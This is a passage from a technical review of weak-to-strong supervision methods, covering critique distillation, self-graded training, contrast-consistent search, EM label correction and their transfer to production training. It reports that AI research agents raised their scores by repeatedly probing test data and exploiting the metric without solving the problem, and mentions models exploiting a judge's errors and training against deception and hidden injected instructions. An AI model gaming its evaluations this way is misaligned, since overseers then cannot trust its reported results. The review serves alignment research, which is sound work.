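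*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on revision without feedback. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and humanities essays, and marked each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Asking the models to improve their own answers over five turns barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had missed, most of the larger ones scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of 79.7 points.

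So these models could often fix a problem once somebody pointed it out, but they struggled to find it themselves, which suggests a good critic could help them a lot. However, the feedback came from the marking checklist, and a weak critic would have to notice the omissions on its own. The result also may not apply to IFEval, where the prompt states the requirements, or to AIME, where Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 could improve its own answers.

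*RefCritic* (2025) compares a smaller critic with self-critique. A specially trained 14-billion-parameter critic helped larger models on AIME 2025 in nearly every setting, while self-critique helped little and sometimes hurt. With 32 sampled solutions, the critic raised the score of the reasoning model QwQ by 1.5 points over a majority vote and by 1.1 points over self-critique. These results are encouraging, but both gains are worth less than one problem on the 30-problem contest, and an untrained weak critic might do worse.

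### Training on critiques

A model that needs a critic for every answer has not itself improved. Jin and colleagues therefore developed on-policy critique distillation, which trains the strong model to answer as if it had already received the critique. "On-policy" means that the critiques concern the model's own current answers. Each round works as follows:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
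2. The weak critic comments on each answer, and the strong model revises it.
3. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
4. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the question and the critique. At each point in the original answer, it gives probabilities for the next token.
5. The strong model, which sees only the question, trains to match those probabilities.

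If $x$ is the question, $f$ the critique and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the original answer, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose the model has written that alpha particles are "the lightest", and the critic asks it to check their mass. With that comment in view, the frozen copy might give "heaviest" a probability of 70% where the model without the comment gives it 20%. Training moves the 20% towards 70%. The student never trains on the critic's wording, or even on the text of the revised answer, which serves only to test the critique. This avoids the main drawback of weak written answers.

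For IFEval, the strong model was again the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Its average score rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, which it still held at the end of training. It had reached 72.1% with a critic present, so training achieved about two thirds of the gain seen with the critic.

The science results were much less stable. Qwen3-4B trained on 129 GPQA questions with critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On 121 other questions, its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% during training, then fell to 39.3%. Stopping at the peak requires using correct answers to find it, which Burns and colleagues called cheating.

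The filter also depends on correct answers. On GPQA, the experimenters need the answer key to tell whether a revision is right, and they use it to choose which of the weak model's comments the student learns from. A person supervising a superhuman model would have no such key.

The filter also doesn't require the first answer to be wrong. If the strong model was already right and stayed right after an unhelpful critique, the revision passes the correctness check, and only the check on relevance and usefulness can reject the critique. Jin and colleagues don't report results for training on unfiltered critiques, on the strong model's own critiques, or directly on the correct answers. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much the weak critic contributed.

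*Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares training on critique-guided revisions with ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B-Base, the weaker model, revised answers using critiques that contained the correct answer, and Qwen3-8B learned from the revisions. Its average score rose by 12.3 points to 65.6%, only about two points above the 63.8% achieved by reinforcement learning without the revisions.

### A model that grades itself

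If a strong model can improve its open-ended writing with no supervisor at all, a weak critic should have to beat that result. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, had one model set its own questions, answer them and mark the answers:

1. The model reads a passage, such as part of a medical article, and writes a question and a reference answer based on it.
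2. It writes up to 32 answers to the question without seeing the passage.
3. With the passage in view again, it writes a rubric of up to five criteria, each with a weight.
4. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion and takes the weighted average.
5. It trains by DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

For example, an answer that gets 2 on a criterion with weight 4 and 1 on a criterion with weight 3 scores $(4\times2+3\times1)/7\approx1.57$. When the model marks answers, the passage gives it information it lacked when answering. To discourage padding, Huang and colleagues discarded pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 words.

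They tested a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, and its instruction-tuned version.

| Test | Pretrained, before | Pretrained, after | Instruction-tuned, before | Instruction-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative writing | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| IFEval | 31.8 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| General requests (Arena-Hard) | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |

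Every score rose by about one to five points. But fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on its own reference answers lowered three of its four scores, including Arena-Hard, which fell from 50.1 to 45.9. Comparing answers worked better than imitating them, as it did in the experiments with weak supervisors.

The model was a fairly poor grader overall. On the health questions, it scored 56% of the answers higher than GPT-4o-mini did and 23% lower, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.34. But when the model chose between the best and worst answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with it 85% of the time. In a separate check using rubrics written by human experts, agreement was 79%. Training on random pairs in which one answer had scored higher than the other gave worse results than training on the best and worst answers, so an unreliable judge can be more useful if it only has to separate very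 good answers from very bad ones.

The method still needs some outside help, because people wrote the passages. It also made its training pairs only once, so the results don't show whether the model would learn to exploit its own marking over many rounds. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics and marked the answers instead, the health score hardly changed. A better supervisor may therefore add little when training uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, although Huang and colleagues expect it to matter more for methods that learn from every answer's score.

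## Do methods perfected on two-answer tasks carry over to real training?

Methods developed on two-answer tasks have carried over only partly so far. The best method found for one such task also worked on two others, though less well on code. When researchers tried a related method on production data for a Claude model, it made no measurable difference. The student did not write its answers in any of these tests.

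The evidence comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), in which Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train on weak labels.

### Seven days of people, five days of agents

The agents worked on the chat preference testbed, one of the study's three two-answer testbeds. Wen and colleagues held out the other two, on mathematics and code, to check the results. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model eight times as large. Both are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

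Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known approaches: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, having the strong model label the data without supervision, and training it to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

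The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were able to use the test data to choose among methods and random seeds. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, so a single metric can't be trusted unless people also inspect the methods and try them on data not used in the search.

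### Swapping the two replies

One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a technique from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS looks for a model's own view of what is true without using any labels. It relies on the fact that a clear-cut question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its answer. The experimenters attach each answer to the question in turn, record the model's internal activations, and train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. The loss is

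$$L = \big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 50% to everything.

For chat preferences, the two versions are the same pair of replies in opposite orders. The agents' method then works as follows:

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. The probe separates better replies from worse ones but can't tell which side is which. Choose the side that agrees with most of the weak labels.
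3. Give a high weight to pairs where the probe and the weak label agree and almost none to pairs where they disagree. Train the student once through a sample drawn with these weights.
4. Make small random changes to the student's trainable parameters, and move them in whichever direction raises a consistency score on 200 unlabelled pairs. Repeat this many times.
5. Do all of this with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the extreme ones.

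The consistency score in step 4 uses the student's probability that the reply shown first is better. Write $p_{AB}$ for that probability when reply A comes first and $p_{BA}$ when reply B does. The score for a pair is

$$\big(1-|p_{AB}-(1-p_{BA})|\big)\times|2p_{AB}-1|.$$

A student that gives reply A 90% whether it comes first or second scores 0.8, while one that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first scores only 0.16.

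This score doesn't measure whether the student prefers the right reply, so a student that always preferred the longer one would do very well. The weak labels have to prevent this, which they do only by setting the probe's direction in step 2 and the student's starting point in step 3. The gain comes mostly from the strong model's own consistency, so a PGR of 0.93 is a strong example of elicitation, though not of learning much from a supervisor.

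A written explanation has no order to reverse. The nearest substitute would be to have the student write several explanations and reward it when they don't contradict each other. If the student writes in one that alpha particles are the lightest and in another that they are the heaviest, at least one must be wrong. But two good explanations may make different points. A vague explanation also contradicts nothing, so training on this score could easily teach the student to be vague. The method would also need a way to judge whether two explanations conflict.

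A smaller step is to go from pairs to rankings. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) adapts the prompts, the loss and the probe so that CCS can rank a list of items. The method could rank ten explanations of alpha decay, for example, but it wouldn't generate them.

### Balanced classes

CCS also works best when the two answers are equally common in the training data. Comparisons provide this automatically, because showing every pair in both orders makes the first reply the better one exactly half the time. Judging whether a program is correct has no such symmetry, and Wen and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. Their purpose was to stop models from guessing the label from the difficulty, but the balance also suits methods of this kind. Another of the agents' methods, Overlap Density, keeps the half of the weak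 labels that fit best with the strong model's internal representations, and then evens out the two classes. (The confidence loss of 2023 relied on balanced classes as well.)

In real data, nobody knows the balance in advance. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) varied the share of correct solutions in a set of school mathematics problems from 0% to 100%. They also trained on sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and tested whether each method could pick out malicious ones. In other tests, they added features that a model may notice more readily than truth, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with one of the solutions. No technique they tried, including CCS, was reliable under any of these conditions. Combining several predictors, as the agents' method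 does with its 16 seeds, helped only partly.

Those techniques used either no labels or labels from an easier task. Weak labels on the task itself might steer a probe away from an irrelevant feature, unless the weak supervisor relies on the same feature. For example, if a small model rates long replies higher, its labels would reinforce a probe's reliance on length.

Free text has no classes to balance. Experimenters could instead choose the training answers so that no length, style or conclusion dominates, but this only works for features they have thought of. It also wouldn't balance good answers against bad ones, since telling them apart is the problem to be solved. Open-ended requests also often have no definite answer, which is another condition Canavan and colleagues tested. They mixed mathematics problems with political opinions and wanted a method to be confident about the mathematics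 and undecided about the opinions.

### Two error rates

EM Posterior, which has a PGR of 0.78, is designed to correct the weak labels before the student trains on them. EM stands for expectation–maximization, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden facts and estimating the model that produced the data. Here, the hidden fact is which reply is really better.

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders. Each time, record the margin, meaning how much more likely it is to answer "A" than "B".
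2. Estimate how often the weak supervisor is wrong on pairs like this one, given its confidence, the size and stability of the strong model's margins, and whether the two models agree.
3. Combine the strong model's opinion with the weak label to get a corrected probability.
4. Train the student on the corrected probabilities, use its predictions to estimate the supervisor's errors again, and recompute. Do this twice.

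Two numbers describe the supervisor's errors on a given pair. One is the true-positive rate $a$, the probability that it chooses reply A when A is better. The other is the false-positive rate $b$, the probability that it chooses A when A is worse. If the strong model initially gives A a probability $\pi$ of being better and the supervisor chooses A, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi+b(1-\pi)}.$$

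If the supervisor chooses B, $1-a$ and $1-b$ take the places of $a$ and $b$.

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, so $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.4, and the strong model gives A a probability of 70%. The corrected probability of A is 78% if the weak label is A and 61% if it is B, so a wrong weak label lowers the probability of A but leaves it the more likely answer.

When a task has only two answers, two error rates fully describe the supervisor's mistakes. With $c$ options, a full description needs $c(c-1)$ rates, one for each way to mistake one option for another. That is 12 rates for a four-option question and 999,000 for ImageNet's thousand classes. For written answers, it would need the probability of every text the supervisor might write.

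A more practical replacement would split each answer into separate claims and estimate the two error rates for claims. "Skin stops alpha particles" and "alpha particles are the lightest" would each get a corrected probability, and the strong model could rewrite the explanation using only the claims that are probably true. This would combine the error model with label refinement. But it wouldn't detect what the supervisor left out, such as the danger of swallowing the source, and it would treat an explanation as a list of facts, although much of its quality depends on how the facts connect.

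Some of the agents' other ideas would need fewer changes. In one, the student trains for two rounds on the half of the weak labels that the supervisor was most confident about, then for three rounds on all of them at half the learning rate. This requires only a confidence score for each label, which for worked solutions could be the share of repeated attempts that reach the same final answer. This method's PGR was 0.68, so some of the CCS method's advantage may come from the structure that free text lacks.

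### Transfer to other data and other subjects

The closest test of transfer used other preference data. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of rated replies. Half of the testing used new pairs from these collections, and the rest used RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two separate tests for reward models. The PGR figures above include both halves, so the methods do work on somewhat unfamiliar comparisons, though the agents saw their scores on these tests throughout.

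Mathematics and code are a cleaner test because the agents hadn't searched for methods on them. Wen and colleagues took two methods found on chat preferences and adjusted their settings without adding or removing any parts. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was about twice that of the human-tuned approaches. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

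Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much poorer on code. That description fits EM Posterior, which starts from those predictions. If the strong model gives a wrong program a 70% probability, the formula above will favor that mistake over a correct weak label.

The change of subject mattered even though there were still only two possible answers. For a method to work, the strong model must already be able to judge answers usefully, and it may well be able to do this for chat replies but not for difficult programs.

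### Production data for Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tried EM Posterior on comparisons of how helpful chat replies were, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the method named in the study is EM Posterior, which scored lower than the CCS method. The CCS method, which transferred best, therefore seems not to have been tested in the production system.

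This was also a two-answer task, so free text can't explain the result. It is closer to the 2023 reward-modelling result, where naive fine-tuning recovered little of the performance gap on ChatGPT's comparison data.

According to Wen and colleagues, the strong model's margins were too small to correct the labels. They had asked it to choose between "A" and "B" with a single token, and on production data it barely favoured one over the other. If the strong model gives A 52% instead of 70%, the formula puts the corrected probability of A at 62% when the supervisor chooses A and 42% when it chooses B. The weak label then decides every case, and training the student becomes something like naive fine-tuning on less confident labels.

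They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and that the method may be sound. For example, they didn't let the model reason before choosing, and they didn't compare the probabilities it assigned to longer continuations.

An earlier experiment with the same Claude model gives this explanation some support. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models label comparisons with no supervisor. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, subject to simple rules (for example, A and B can't each be better than the other). When prompted with one example at a time, pretrained Llama models often did no better than guessing. When the prompt included the other labels, the same models produced labels about as useful for training as correct ones on mathematics and on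 common misconceptions. Testing a pretrained model on one example at a time can therefore badly understate its ability, though the production comparisons may have been harder for other reasons.

### From comparisons to a written assistant

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* is also the best evidence that two-way labels made without people can shape free text. The pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 5,000 pairs of replies using the algorithm just described. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, using a reward model based on production-grade human labels. On average the two did about equally well, with the unsupervised one ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. The scores came from the better-trained reward model used for Claude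 Opus 4, and people might rate the assistants somewhat differently.

Developers may therefore not need the replacements considered above. They could keep the swap test unchanged for comparing explanations and use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write them. But the assistant could still learn to exploit its judge's errors.

That experiment had no weak supervisor. In one test, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the algorithm to label pairs of poems by quality. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems or the instructions revealed the preference. Even quite unreliable labels from a weak supervisor would contain some information about it.

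### Behaviour as the target

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up, moved from the accuracy of labels to how models behave. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. In many of the tests, a language model grades free-form replies or whole conversations. The best methods reduced all ten kinds, and the improvements mostly held up in simulated conversations that the agents had not optimised for. The agents had to work on several tests at once to achieve this. When they worked on a single test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, their method closed 71% of the distance to a perfect score on that test, but 2% on one related test and −12% on another.

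Anthropic presents this work as building on the April study, but the newer work didn't use weak supervision in the sense used here, because the labels didn't come from a less capable model. The training examples came mainly from templates, public datasets and the trained model's own outputs, and benchmark scores determined which methods were kept. The agents were also not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

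In one trial that comes closer to real training, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet acted as the researcher, proposing about 50 datasets and using an automated audit to find out which ones worked. A supervisor that can't judge the stronger model's work would have no such audit.
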